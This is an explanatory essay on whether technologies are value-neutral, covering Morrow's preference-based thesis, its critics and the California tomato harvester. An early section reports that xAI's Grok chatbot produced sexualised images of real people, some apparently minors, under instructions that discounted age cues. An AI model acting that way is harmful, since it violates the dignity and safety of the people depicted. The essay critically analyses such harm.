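# Are technologies value-neutral tools? The argument from strategic and behavioural effects

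## What people mean when they call technology neutral

The neutrality thesis is the claim that only the uses of technologies, or the people who use them, can be good or bad, not the technologies themselves. Philosophers of technology have debated it for decades, and many people outside philosophy accept it without argument. The usual illustration is a knife, which one person uses to murder an innocent stranger and another uses to peel an orange for someone who is starving. On this view, the knife is a mere instrument in both cases, and it would make no sense to praise or condemn it. Boaz Miller sums up the view this way in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* before arguing against it. People apply the same reasoning to firearms when they say that "guns don't kill people; people kill people."

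Most academic philosophers who write about technology reject the thesis, as Miller also notes, but for different reasons. Some hold that objects can have values built into them. David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues from economics that an invention can lead ordinary, decent people to bad results by changing what they must give up to choose each option. Whether he is right depends a good deal on exactly what he is denying, which the slogans leave unclear.

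### The slogan in use

The philosopher Eric Katz called the neutrality of artefacts "perhaps the oldest commonplace about the nature of technology". Dyrud (2017) quotes him in *Ethics and Artifacts*, along with several people who have expressed the idea. David Sarnoff, a radio pioneer, complained at the University of Notre Dame in 1955 that people make scapegoats of their instruments, even though "the products of modern science are not in themselves good or bad". Simon Ramo, a founding member of the US National Academy of Engineering, thought it obvious to everyone that science and technology are "mere tools for civilized man". The linguist Noam Chomsky has compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull equally well. The mathematician Hannah Fry, whom Heyndels (2023) quotes in *Technology and Neutrality*, makes the same point about algorithms. One of her examples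 is GPS, which began as an aid for launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently began to grant large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on Musk's social network X. Many of these requests were to undress the person shown. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that the non-profit group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok had generated over about a week and judged that 2% of them depicted someone who looked 18 or younger. An X account named DogeDesigner defended the chatbot, writing that blaming Grok for such pictures was like blaming a pen for bad writing. According to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*, Musk replied to that post on 3 January 2026 that anyone who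 made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. When another user argued that Photoshop could do the same thing and that the law should punish the user and not the platform, Musk replied "Exactly", according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk’s ‘exactly’ on Grok sexualised deepfakes revives debate on AI*.

### Three claims in one

Statements like these conflate three claims. The first is that artefacts contain no values. The second is that users are at fault whenever a technology has bad effects. The third is that inventors therefore don't have to answer for what they make. People who repeat the slogan tend to infer the second claim from the first and the third from the second, but neither inference is safe.

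The computer scientist Wayne Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, holds that artefacts contain no values. He compares a new technology to a tunnel that opens a direct route between two towns. The tunnel gives people a new way to get where they already wanted to go, and only their use of it reveals what they value. Iba does not excuse inventors, though. He objects that finding values in machines relieves people of responsibility, including those who make technologies as well as those who use them.

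In *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, the journalist Taylor Lorenz (2026) makes a similar argument about Grok. News outlets had reported that the chatbot "apologised" for the images. Lorenz objects that a chatbot is a software tool, which has no intentions and cannot take responsibility for anything, and she concludes that xAI and Musk ought to answer for the images. DogeDesigner used the same premise, that the tool has no will of its own, to argue that the tool was not to blame. The premise alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the maker is responsible.

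Someone who asks a chatbot to undress a stranger does wrong, but the company that built the chatbot may also do wrong, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on the other. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists decisions made by xAI rather than by its users. The company's standing instructions told the model that the words "teenage" and "girl" in a request need not mean that the person is under age. Its software already recognised explicit pictures and put a warning over them, so xAI could have used it to block them. Unlike Photoshop, Grok also posted its results straight to a public network.

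Even so, the Grok affair is weak evidence against the claim that bad effects are always the users' fault, because many of the users wanted something that anyone can condemn them for wanting. Refuting that claim requires a case in which decent people know what they are doing and the results are still bad, which is the kind of case Morrow tries to construct. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, the thesis's best-known defender, makes a different claim, that artefacts do not have, embed or contain values. An essay on the gun slogan at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) raises both issues, objecting that guns make killing more likely and that a technology can embody values. These objections are separate, since a gun might well make killing more likely without embodying values.

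People also apply the slogan inconsistently. Scott Berkun, in *Good, Evil and Technology*, remarks that toolmakers often take credit for the good that people do with their products and ignore the harm. But if users alone are responsible for what happens, the maker of a hammer deserves no credit for the houses built with it. Morrow's version of the thesis avoids this inconsistency by covering both good and bad consequences.

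### Artefacts, values and preferences

In this debate, an artefact is an object that people make on purpose to perform a function. Heyndels takes both parts of this definition from the philosophical literature. The definition excludes a path that walkers wear into a field unintentionally, and it excludes a beaver's dam because people did not make it. Miller, who thinks technology as a whole is too hard to define in passing, uses the same narrow notion and leaves out comprehensive systems such as a city or a state bureaucracy. Software counts as an artefact here, although some definitions mention only material things. The function a designer intends for an object does not determine how people will use it. Most accounts of Alfred Nobel, for example, deny that he meant dynamite for killing people.

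A preference is a particular person's desire for one outcome over another, such as staying dry over getting wet, whereas a value, as Heyndels uses the word, is something that people can endorse or live by, such as fairness, loyalty or autonomy. Pitt instead defines a value as an endorsement, by a person or a group, of a state of affairs that they prefer and that moves them to act. Miller objects that this comes close to deciding in advance that technology is neutral, since it is hard to see how a bridge could endorse anything. He also points out that someone can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics. He proposes that a value is whatever serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which at least leaves open whether an object can have a value in it.

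The difference between values and preferences matters here because Morrow's argument relies on preferences throughout. He asks what users want, what they must give up to get it, and what happens when that changes. A reader can accept his whole argument without deciding whether a bridge can embody a value.

Philosophers also distinguish instrumental value from final value. Something has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else, and final value if it has worth as an end, as safety and justice do. Defenders of neutrality can accept that a sharp knife has instrumental value because it is good for cutting. The dispute is about final value. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whose analysis Miller reports, contrast the knife with a sea dike. A knife's function is to cut, which is plainly distinct from the ends that cutting may serve. A sea dike's function is to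 protect people from floods, and van de Poel and Kroes find it hard to separate this from the end of keeping people safe. Pitt and his critics disagree about whether it follows that the dike itself embodies safety.

### Determinism, designers and neutral laws

Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main force behind social change and that people's choices do little to steer it. Someone can hold this view and also believe that technology is neutral. An engineer might think, for example, that AI is coming whatever anyone does and that its effects will depend entirely on its users. Some critics of determinism do appeal to neutrality, according to a guide to the subject from Aberystwyth University. They argue that if everything depends on how we choose to use our tools, then technology does not determine what happens. But for Michael Shallis, cited in the same guide, accepting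 that technology is neutral means accepting the "technological imperative", the idea that people must build whatever they can build.

One can also reject both. The French thinker Jacques Ellul came close to determinism, insisting that techniques have effects of their own however people use them. Morrow claims much less. In his model, an invention changes people's incentives, and some of them then choose differently, but it does not force anyone to do anything or change anyone's preferences. A sale price influences shoppers in the same way, and such influence is compatible with free choice in any ordinary sense.

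A related claim is that designers have values, which shape what they design. Nobody in the debate disputes this. As Costa and Andrade (2024) explain in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, even Pitt, who defends neutrality, holds that every human decision is value-laden and that any artefact is the product of a great many decisions. He argues that artefacts are neutral because, with so many people's values involved, there is no principled way to pick out one value as the artefact's own. Morrow, who argues against neutrality, sets aside studies of how values influence developers because they concern a different kind of value-neutrality. Showing that an engineer was prejudiced or idealistic therefore does not by itself show that the product is good or bad.

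Lawyers use the word in yet another sense, calling a regulation "technology-neutral" when it prescribes or forbids a result and leaves open the technical means. A ban on publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent is neutral in this sense if it applies equally to a photograph, a drawing and an AI-generated image. A legislator can vote for such a ban and still believe that image generators do more harm than good.

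### A claim about every possible technology

Heyndels argues that the thesis is best read as a claim of necessity, that nothing could be a technological artefact without being morally neutral. His evidence is largely the wording that both camps use. Kroes and van de Poel take their opponents to be saying that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, and Pitt writes that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". The reasons people give for neutrality also fit this reading. Chomsky's point that hammers are indifferent doesn't depend on examining particular hammers. If a hammer is neutral because it cares about nothing and does nothing until somebody picks it up, then so is every other inanimate object, including those no one has invented yet. Morrow's reconstruction of the case for neutrality likewise relies on no particular feature of any technology.

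A claim this strong is easy to refute in principle, because one sound counterexample is enough, even a hypothetical one. The best-known candidate is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political scientist Langdon Winner maintained that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep buses, and the Black passengers who would have ridden them, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but Heyndels argues that if someone *could* build bridges that embodied a racist value, the thesis is false whatever Moses did. Critics can also grant that hammers are perfectly neutral, since they claim only that some exception is possible.

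A counterexample has to fit the claim it is meant to refute. City benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them are a plausible counterexample to the claim that artefacts contain no values. They are a weak counterexample to the claim that bad effects are the users' fault, because a defender of that claim can reply that only a callous authority would install them. Morrow allows that a defender could make the same kind of reply even about the Nazi gas chambers, since no one would have built them without vicious preferences.

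A successful counterexample proves less than critics sometimes want, because the next technology might still be as neutral as a hammer. A defender can fall back on the claim that most technologies are neutral, or on a weaker thesis that Heyndels mentions, that artefacts do embody values but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that it makes sense to add up values in this way. But the defender can no longer call a particular product neutral merely because it is a tool, and someone has to examine the product itself.

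### Who holds the thesis, and what depends on it

Costa and Andrade name engineers and scientists as the usual supporters of the neutrality view. Heyndels, citing Katz, adds students of engineering, business and computer science, though this is based on discussions, not a survey. Careful published defences are rare. Pitt's is the fullest, and Iba's short paper is another. Iba says he would have to revisit his argument if AI systems ever became advanced enough to make value judgements.

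In practice, the thesis affects whom a society tries to restrain. Morrow observes that scientists and engineers sometimes invoke it to defend unrestricted research, including research into deliberately altering the global climate. On this view, anyone worried about misuse should try to restrain the misusers rather than the inventors. Heyndels warns that developers can use the same reasoning to evade responsibility for the effects of their products.

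Governments did not follow that reasoning over Grok. Chan reports that India told X to act against offending users and ordered a review of the chatbot's technical design and governance, while Malaysia's regulator investigated users and said it would summon the company. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers. Telegraph India describes a visible drop in explicit fakes but gives no count. If the drop was real, a higher price was enough to produce it without any improvement in users' tastes.

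The question of who is responsible for the images has since gone to court. In July 2026, Masnick and Bode reported in *grok*, their collected stories on the chatbot at the news site Techdirt, that xAI had sued one of its users over the images. The company was already facing lawsuits from people who hold it liable for them.

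## Morrow's statement of the thesis and the argument for it

The lawsuits over Grok are about who is at fault for a harm, and Morrow builds the same question into his version of the neutrality thesis. Pitt asks whether artefacts contain values. Morrow instead takes the thesis to mean that inventing a technology can make the world worse only if some people want something condemnable or its users don't know what they are doing.

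### The two halves and their terms

Morrow formulates the thesis in two parts. According to the first, inventing a new technology T can have bad consequences on balance only if some people's preferences relevant to T are vicious, or if users whose relevant preferences are minimally decent act in ignorance. According to the second, inventing T can have good consequences on balance only if people's relevant preferences are minimally decent, or if users with vicious ones act in ignorance. Both parts give only necessary conditions, so a defender of the thesis need not claim that vicious users always do harm or that decent users always do good.

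A preference is vicious if merely having it shows a vice for which others may rightly condemn the person. Morrow's examples are wanting to see an ethnic group oppressed and wanting an innocent person harmed, which show cruelty or callousness. He adds that other vicious preferences might show greed, cowardice, recklessness, intemperance or laziness.

Every other preference is minimally decent. This low bar admits heroic preferences and everyday ones, such as wanting one's children to do well, but also some common faults, such as unwillingness to routinely make major sacrifices for others, too little resolve to keep to a hard diet, and the usual impatience about the future. The boundary is not sharp, since Morrow lists laziness and intemperance as vices but treats giving up on an exercise regime as a forgivable weakness. He tells readers who would condemn one of these faults to substitute one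 of their own that they think others should not condemn them for. The placement of the boundary matters because a defender of the thesis can always reply that the users in a supposed counterexample were vicious after all.

A preference is relevant to T if it affects whether or how a person uses T. On a rainy day, wanting to stay dry is relevant to an umbrella, but preferring pizza to pastries is not. This restriction prevents a defender of the thesis from blaming an invention's bad effects on unrelated vices. The wording still makes the thesis easy to defend because, taken literally, it requires only that somebody has a vicious preference relevant to T. For almost any invention somebody does, whether or not that person causes much of the harm. Morrow avoids this problem by testing the thesis on users who have no such preferences.

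"On balance" means after counting all of an invention's good and bad effects. A technology may kill a great many people and still fall outside the first half if it does even more good.

Finally, ignorance includes the kinds Aristotle discussed, such as not knowing what one is doing, to whom, or with what. It also includes moral ignorance, such as a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Morrow illustrates the second half of the thesis with a man who shoots a stranger for the thrill of it, unaware that the stranger was about to bomb a market. The killer's vicious preference leads to a good result only because of his ignorance.

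Morrow returned to the subject in a chapter for Robson and Tsou's anthology *Technology Ethics* (2023). Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), who side with Pitt, report in *The Ethics of Technology* that Morrow describes the neutral view there as the claim that a technology's results depend on its users' decisions and intentions. His earlier definition, based on preferences, is more exact because it covers a callous person who intends no harm but does not care who gets hurt, whom a definition based on intentions might miss.

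### Gas chambers, thalidomide and the aeroplane

By this formulation, the Nazi gas chambers count as neutral no matter how foreseeable their effects were, because no one without vicious preferences would have built them. By contrast, Katz (2005), in *On the neutrality of technology*, presents the Holocaust death camps as a counter-example to neutrality, and Heyndels lists the gas chambers among the usual examples of technologies that seem to embody moral values.

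The two verdicts are compatible. In a later essay, *The Nazi Engineers*, Katz (2011) describes the engineers and architects who designed the machinery of genocide. He infers from the efficiency of the camps that these professionals knew what they were doing, and says they embraced an evil ideology. A defender of Morrow's formulation would expect this. But Katz also writes of the values that an engineer "embodies through his technological products", which is a claim about what artefacts contain. The gas chambers may well refute Pitt's formulation without refuting Morrow's.

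Thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug, did far more harm than good through its side effects. Morrow allows that its inventors and users may all have had decent preferences. The drug still counts as neutral because they did not know what it would do.

Morrow uses the history of the aeroplane to show why neutrality appeals to people. Italy used aeroplanes to kill people in its war with Turkey in 1911–1912, less than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight, and bombers later burned Dresden and Tokyo and dropped nuclear bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet few people presumably blame the aviation pioneers, who did not build aeroplanes for war. This history does little to test Morrow's formulation, because somebody would first have to decide whether aviation has done more harm than good, and Morrow doesn't attempt it. If it has done more good, only the second half of the thesis applies, and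 the ordinary wishes of travellers satisfy it easily. If it has done more harm, a defender of the thesis must trace the harm to vice or ignorance, but some of the people who ordered or flew the raids may have wanted only to protect their own country.

### The argument for neutrality

Before attacking the thesis, Morrow constructs an argument for it on the defender's behalf. Its steps are these:

1. An invention has no effect on the world unless some agent uses it, or other people react to the use that someone might make of it.
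2. An agent who uses an invention in a certain way intends to bring about some effect.
3. That effect is either good or bad on balance, and the agent either knows which it will be or does not.
4. An agent who knows that the effect will be good has minimally decent preferences, because it is decent to desire good outcomes.
5. An agent who knows that the effect will be bad has vicious preferences, because people who desire bad outcomes deserve condemnation.
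6. If the agent does not know, the effect is due to the agent's ignorance.
7. So in every possible case, whatever the technology, the user's preferences or ignorance account for the good or bad effect, and the technology does not.

The opening step is more careful than the slogan about guns because it allows for reactions to possible use. A missile that no one ever fires can still change what a neighbouring state does. But the step assumes that the agents are people. John Danaher, who wrote the IEET essay, points out that a technology might one day develop its own preferences and act on them. In December 2017, he thought AI had almost reached that stage. The effects of such a machine would still come about through an agent, but that agent would be the technology itself, so a defender of neutrality could no longer clear the technology by blaming the agent.

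If we set such machines aside, the argument looks sound, because the alternatives it considers seem to cover every possibility. Morrow does not say which step he rejects. He then presents his economic model of how inventions change behaviour, and the counterexamples that follow show that two of the steps are unreliable.

### Foreseeing harm and wanting it

The argument moves from the claim that an agent *knew* an effect would be bad to the claim that the agent *desired* it. But people often foresee effects that they do not desire. Suppose a man buys a petrol leaf blower that saves him an hour a week but spoils the morning for twenty neighbours, and he knows that the bad effects outweigh the good. He wants to save time but doesn't want the noise, and he would gladly have bought a silent machine at the same price.

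He may still be to blame, because accepting a harm can be as bad as wanting it. According to FASPE, a fellowship programme in professional ethics, the Nazi regime asked the firm Topf and Sons in 1939 to provide ovens for its camps. The firm responded with designs for more efficient crematoria and gave unsolicited advice on venting the gas chambers. Even if its engineers cared only about the contract and the quality of their work, their indifference to mass murder would deserve as much condemnation as a wish for it.

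A defender could therefore repair the argument by claiming that anyone who knowingly *accepts* a bad result has a vicious preference. This is plainly true of the gas chambers but much less plausible for the leaf blower. Morrow says in a footnote that, within limits and in certain settings such as competitive markets, it is arguably not vicious to impose burdens on others for the benefit of oneself, one's family or one's country. If those burdens outweigh the benefits, the user does harm on balance without a vicious preference. Morrow adds that the total harm may be large when a small elite uses a technology in ways that burden everyone else.

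What people know about an outcome is a poor guide to their motives, whether the outcome is good or bad. The owner of a drug company may know that a new medicine will cure thousands but care only about getting richer than his brother. It would be odd to infer from his knowledge that his preferences are decent. This case does not refute the second half of the thesis, since the patients who take the medicine are also users and want only to get well.

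### One agent, many users

The other unsafe step in the argument is from a single agent who brings about a single effect to the total effect of an invention, which is what the thesis is about. Most inventions have many users, and their acts combine.

A navigation app might show drivers a short cut through a quiet street. One car saves its driver two minutes and disturbs nobody, but five hundred cars a morning make the street unpleasant to live in and dangerous for children, and the short cut is soon as slow as the main road. If we apply the argument to each driver separately, we find either a small benefit that the driver knew about or hardly any effect at all. We find nobody who knowingly caused the bad result, even though the drivers may understand very well how it came about.

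A crowd of strangers has no joint preference that anyone could condemn, which counts against a defender's possible reply that the drivers together knew what would happen and chose it. Each driver can choose only whether to add one car, and the street will be much the same whatever she does.

Morrow's two kinds of counterexample correspond roughly to these two gaps. In collective action problems, many people's reasonable acts together produce a result none of them wants. In short-sighted choices, people foresee a later harm to themselves that they do not want, but go ahead for something pleasant now.

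### Danaher's objection to the ignorance clause

Danaher accepts most of Morrow's formulation but finds its references to ignorance confusing. He worries that they make neutrality "too easy to establish". If any ignorance is enough, every harmful invention whose effects surprised people counts as neutral. Since ignorance is only sometimes blameworthy, he thinks it would make more sense to call a technology neutral only when people were to blame for the ignorance they acted in.

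Morrow's own article supports this. In introducing the idea behind the thesis, he describes the users responsible for bad effects as reckless, negligent or malicious, and traces those effects to "some moral failure on the users' part". Later he writes that the dispute is about whether moral responsibility always leads back to a moral failing in the users. Someone who takes a prescribed pill in good faith has no such failing. The formal statement of the thesis is therefore more lenient than the idea it is meant to capture.

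Thalidomide shows what the change would mean in practice. On Morrow's wording, people's ignorance of the harm is enough for the drug to count as neutral, so nobody needs to investigate what the manufacturer could have found out. On Danaher's, we must also ask whether those who made or prescribed the drug should have known. If they should have, they are to blame and the drug is neutral. If no one could have known, no human fault explains the harm, and Danaher would take this as a reason to think that the drug was not neutral.

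Danaher's version is closer to how people normally assign blame, but it makes the thesis very easy to refute, because one harmful side effect that nobody could have predicted would be enough. A defender would hardly accept that as a refutation, since no one who says that technology is neutral means to deny that unlucky accidents happen.

The choice matters less than it seems for Morrow's argument, because any counterexample to his lenient version also defeats Danaher's stricter one. A counterexample to Morrow's version needs users who are neither vicious nor ignorant, and users who are not ignorant cannot be ignorant in a blameworthy way. The leniency only makes Morrow's own task harder, mainly because he includes moral ignorance. Someone who spends every evening watching television may have a mistaken idea of what a good life is, and a defender of the thesis could then attribute the wasted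 years to ignorance. Morrow's examples therefore have to involve people who know that they would be better off doing something else.

### Why Morrow attacks so strong a version

Morrow calls his target a "strong version" of the thesis, meaning one that is hard to refute. Heyndels uses the phrase differently, for the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values.

Morrow makes the thesis so hard to refute because he thinks its defenders can answer several earlier objections. The philosopher Hans Radder understands a technology as a working system that stays stable only while people conform to certain norms, so anyone who adopts the technology must adopt the norms too. A defender can grant this and add that, if the norms are objectionable, only bad people will keep the system running. The philosophers Illies and Meijers argue that technologies make some options, including wrong ones, available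 or more noticeable. A defender can reply that anyone who offers this as an excuse is admitting moral weakness. Both replies blame the users, so neither works if the users have done nothing that anyone could condemn.

Miller observes that critics of neutrality typically refine the thesis and then look for clear counterexamples. Morrow does the same, but his refinement favours his opponents. He does not use the gas chambers as a counterexample, though most critics would regard them as their best case, and he also excludes every harm that users did not foresee. He needs only one kind of case in which decent, well-informed people do harm on balance. To dismiss it, a defender of neutrality has to find fault with people much like himself.

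This strictness also excludes much ordinary wrongdoing. Many people have some vicious preferences and a conscience that usually holds them back. Morrow suggests representing conscience as a penalty that a person subtracts from the benefit of a wrongful act. Suppose a spiteful act is worth 5 to someone, it takes effort worth 2, and her conscience imposes a penalty of 4. The total is −1, so she refrains. An invention that removes the effort raises the total to +1, so she goes ahead, though her spite and conscience are unchanged. The invention is neutral under the strict formulation, because she had a vicious preference all along. Morrow proposes the penalty to separate the invention's contribution to the harm from that of her spite.

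## How an invention changes costs and markets: the tomato harvester

An invention can remove costs, such as the effort that a spiteful act takes. Morrow's economic model extends this idea to every kind of goal, including those that nobody feels guilty about.

### Lower costs and different choices

Morrow defines an invention as any technological innovation that lets some people reach a goal more efficiently than before, or reach one that was previously beyond them. The definition covers a better web browser, an interstellar spacecraft and even a new business process, but not a mousetrap worse than those already on sale, which hardly anyone would use. He treats an impossible goal as one that would take infinite resources, so an invention that makes the goal possible lowers its cost to a finite amount. He doesn't mean this literally, but it lets him say that every invention lowers the cost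 of reaching some goal.

Cost here includes time, discomfort and emotional difficulty as well as money. A microwave oven saves cooking time. A better cancer drug may spare patients several nauseating sessions even if the price is the same. The internet has made it less painful to move away from friends and family, and emotionally easier to say hurtful things to strangers. The model therefore doesn't imply that lower costs are better or worse. Danaher points out in his essay for the IEET that they also help to bring food and medicines to more people.

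Time or money spent on one thing is not available for another, so a person's choice depends on how the costs of the options compare. Morrow's example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes six hours of travel, while the community theatre is close to home. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local one is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. (Economists call these units utility, a measure of how strongly someone prefers things.) After travel, Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, so she chooses the local show. A high-speed train then cuts the journey to one hour each way. Broadway is now worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes to New York.

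Iris has changed her choice without changing her tastes. If everyone values the local show at 6, the train changes the behaviour only of people who value Broadway at between 8 and 12. Someone who values it at 13 was already making the trip, since 13 − 6 = 7, and someone who values it at 7 still chooses the local show, since 7 − 2 = 5. A train that saved Iris only one hour would raise Broadway's net value to 5, so she would still choose the local show.

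In this model, utility stands for whatever a person cares about, so someone who devotes her life to helping others maximises it just as a selfish person does. People need only behave roughly as if they were weighing benefits against drawbacks, whether or not they actually calculate. Danaher suggests that the premise that technology makes some options easier or less expensive may be a truism. That would help Morrow, because a defender of neutrality can hardly deny a truism.

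Iris's switch may also affect people who never take the train. If enough of the audience leaves, the community theatre will close. Her neighbour, who values Broadway at 7, would then get at most 5 from a trip to New York, down from the 6 he got from a local show. He would be worse off because of how other people used the train, even though it made travel cheaper for him. This is a strategic effect, a change in one person's options caused by other people's use of an invention.

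### Action schemes and fixed preferences

Illies and Meijers proposed a similar account in 2009. They use the term "action scheme" for the set of actions open to a person or group in a given situation, together with how attractive each action is. They argue that artefacts matter morally because they change people's action schemes. Morrow accepts the idea and says most of his arguments could be restated in these terms, but he finds the notion expansive and their argument vague.

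An action scheme can show that the train makes an evening on Broadway more attractive to Iris, but not whether she now prefers it to the local theatre. Such effects are also hard to add up across a town of people with different tastes. With numbers, Morrow can compare the two options, add up the effects across the town, and draw on decades of economic research on incentives. But he then has to measure everything on one scale. Hours on a train are easy enough to convert, but it is less obvious how many of them equal the discomfort of insulting somebody to his face. An action scheme can include both without converting one into the other.

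A more serious limitation is that Morrow holds preferences constant, although technologies may change them. After a year of Broadway, Iris might find the amateur singing she used to enjoy hard to sit through, so that a local show is worth 3 to her instead of 6. If the train then stopped running, she would make the six-hour trip for a net value of 4, which she would not have done when the local show was worth 6. The model can represent this change only with a new set of numbers, and it does not explain why they differ from the old ones. It also does not settle whether she is better off, since she ranks the same evenings differently under her old and new tastes.

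The limitation matters little for Morrow's purpose. If an invention made its users crueller, its bad effects would come from vicious preferences, so it would count as neutral under his formulation of the neutrality thesis, odd as that seems. By holding preferences fixed, he avoids a dispute about who is to blame for corrupting them and considers only people whose preferences remain ordinary. The limitation matters more to someone who wants to predict a real product's effects, because products can also change what people want.

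### A machine that raises other people's costs

Morrow illustrates strategic effects with the mechanical tomato harvester, a case he takes from Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The machine moves along a row, cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose. By Winner's figures, it saved five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than 50,000 dollars. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as output rose, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Winner describes a process in which research, invention and profit reinforced one another to the advantage of the largest growers, but he does not allege a plot.

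The machine's price and the saving per ton largely explain who bought it. At a saving of 6 dollars a ton, a 50,000-dollar harvester pays for itself after about 8,300 tons, leaving aside interest and repairs. A farmer who grows 5,000 tons a year recovers the price in under two seasons, while one who grows 500 tons needs almost seventeen years. De la Peña (2013) writes that the price reached 200,000 dollars and that the machine pushed out small farmers who grew tomatoes as a sideline.

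Morrow explains why a farmer without a harvester could not carry on as before. The harvester lets large growers produce tomatoes more cheaply, so they sell them for less and the market price falls. If it falls from 60 dollars a ton to 45, a farmer who picks by hand has to harvest 2.22 tons to earn 100 dollars, up from 1.67. He picks no faster than he used to, so earning the same income takes him a third longer. The harvester has therefore made 100 dollars harder to earn for farmers who did not buy it, as well as easier for those who did.

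Adding production costs to the example shows why one kind of farm grows and the other disappears. If both farmers initially spend 50 dollars a ton, each makes 10 dollars a ton at the old price of 60 dollars. The machine cuts the large grower's cost to 30 dollars, so at the new price of 45 dollars he makes 15 dollars a ton and has a reason to plant more. The small grower still spends 50 dollars, loses 5 dollars on every ton, and eventually stops growing tomatoes. Both still want to make a living from farming, and the large grower has affected the small one only by selling tomatoes.

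The result also depends on how growers can get access to the machine. If small growers could have hired a harvester by the day or bought one jointly, they might have had the same savings without the same outlay. But in the model, markets need not offer such arrangements, and in California most small growers left the business.

### How California changed over

An engineer and a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began work on a tomato harvester in 1949, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). The breeder, Jack Hanna, developed a tomato that could withstand rough handling. By 1961 the manufacturer Blackwelder had a machine on sale, according to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), published by The Henry Ford, an American museum.

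Farmers were slow to buy the harvester. According to De la Peña, about 60 machines picked about 1% of California's industrial crop in 1963. Hand labour then became scarcer and more expensive. Since 1942, the Bracero programme had allowed Mexican labourers to work in the United States on short contracts, and it grew to supply American farms with almost half a million of them a year. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) recount in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* that the Kennedy administration greatly raised the wage farmers had to pay these workers in 1962, and that the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. According to The Henry Ford, machines picked 20% of the crop in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970. Sources differ on the figures for single years, but they all show the same rapid rise.

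The sequence fits Morrow's model, in which relative costs govern choices. The harvester had made machine harvesting cheaper, but growers adopted it widely only when hand harvesting became harder to afford. Labour costs may have influenced the inventors as well. Choices (2012), a magazine of agricultural economics, reports that the expected end of the Bracero programme spurred research on the harvester, though the work had begun some fifteen years before the programme ended. *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* (Martin 2024), written for an advocacy group, reports that research on labour-saving machines shrank in the 1970s, as farm workers became more plentiful and lawsuits challenged the use of public money.

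The end of the Bracero programme also makes it harder to count the jobs that the harvester destroyed. Clemens and his co-authors grouped states by how heavily they had relied on braceros. In the six most dependent states, including California, braceros had made up about a third of the seasonal farm workforce on average. If removing them had helped American workers, wages and employment should have risen faster there than elsewhere. Clemens and his co-authors found no measurable effect on either, which they attribute partly to employers adopting machines and switching crops.

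Their finding suggests that the government removed many of the pickers, and that machines then did work that farmers might otherwise have had to pay Americans more to do. Whether this counts as a lost job depends on what would have happened without the machine. The data cover all seasonal farm work, so they cannot show how tomato pickers in particular fared. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* describes the harvester's effect on the farm labour market as unknown, which is a reason to treat Winner's figure of 32,000 as rough.

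Sources agree more closely about the decline in the number of growers. The Henry Ford reports that it had dropped 82% by 1971, and Winner's figures imply a drop of 85% by 1973. De la Peña adds that tomato growing moved from small fields around Sacramento and Davis to towns near Fresno, which had the flat land and steady irrigation the machine needed.

### The lawsuit against the University of California

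Because a public university had helped to develop the harvester, opponents of the machine could sue the university. In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and a number of farm workers sued the University of California over its emphasis on farm machinery in general, which they said favoured big agricultural businesses at the expense of small farmers and consumers. The university opened a Small Farm Center the same year, in response to the suit according to The Henry Ford.

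The plaintiffs won at trial in 1987. The judge ordered the university to set up a process to ensure that its spending of research money under the Hatch Act, a federal law of 1887, took account of everyone the law was meant to help and put small family farmers first. The *Los Angeles Times* article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* quotes the university's lawyer, who warned that such interference would politicise research. *Setback for Research*, an editorial in the same newspaper, accepted that the tomato machine had concentrated tomato growing among a few big farmers, but said nobody had proved that the university had a conflict of interest or was prejudiced in favour of large businesses.

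The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). The judges found nothing in the Hatch Act that required such a process, and said that a court was not the place to debate national farm policy. They also noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that injured small farmers or anyone else. The litigation therefore does not establish whether the harvester was harmful.

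Morrow's formulation excuses a technology whose users act in ignorance, so it matters what people knew. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in a campaigning magazine, reports that a vice-president of the university admitted that none of its agricultural scientists was studying the impact of its research. Martin mentions researchers who in 1970 urged the government to retrain farm workers whom machines would soon displace, though this advice came too late for the tomato pickers. But people could foresee without a study that a labour-saving machine would reduce the need for workers, and farmers know that a large harvest lowers prices. Ignorance might explain why people underestimated the scale of the change, but it is a poor explanation of why the change happened.

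### Whether the harvester did more harm than good

Morrow's formulation concerns consequences on balance, so the losses of small growers and pickers have to be weighed against everyone else's gains. In an early attempt to do this, *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated society's gross return on the money spent developing the harvester at around 1,000%. Schmitz and Seckler judged that the net return would still have been highly favourable after compensating the displaced workers for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation because they had no organisation to demand it.

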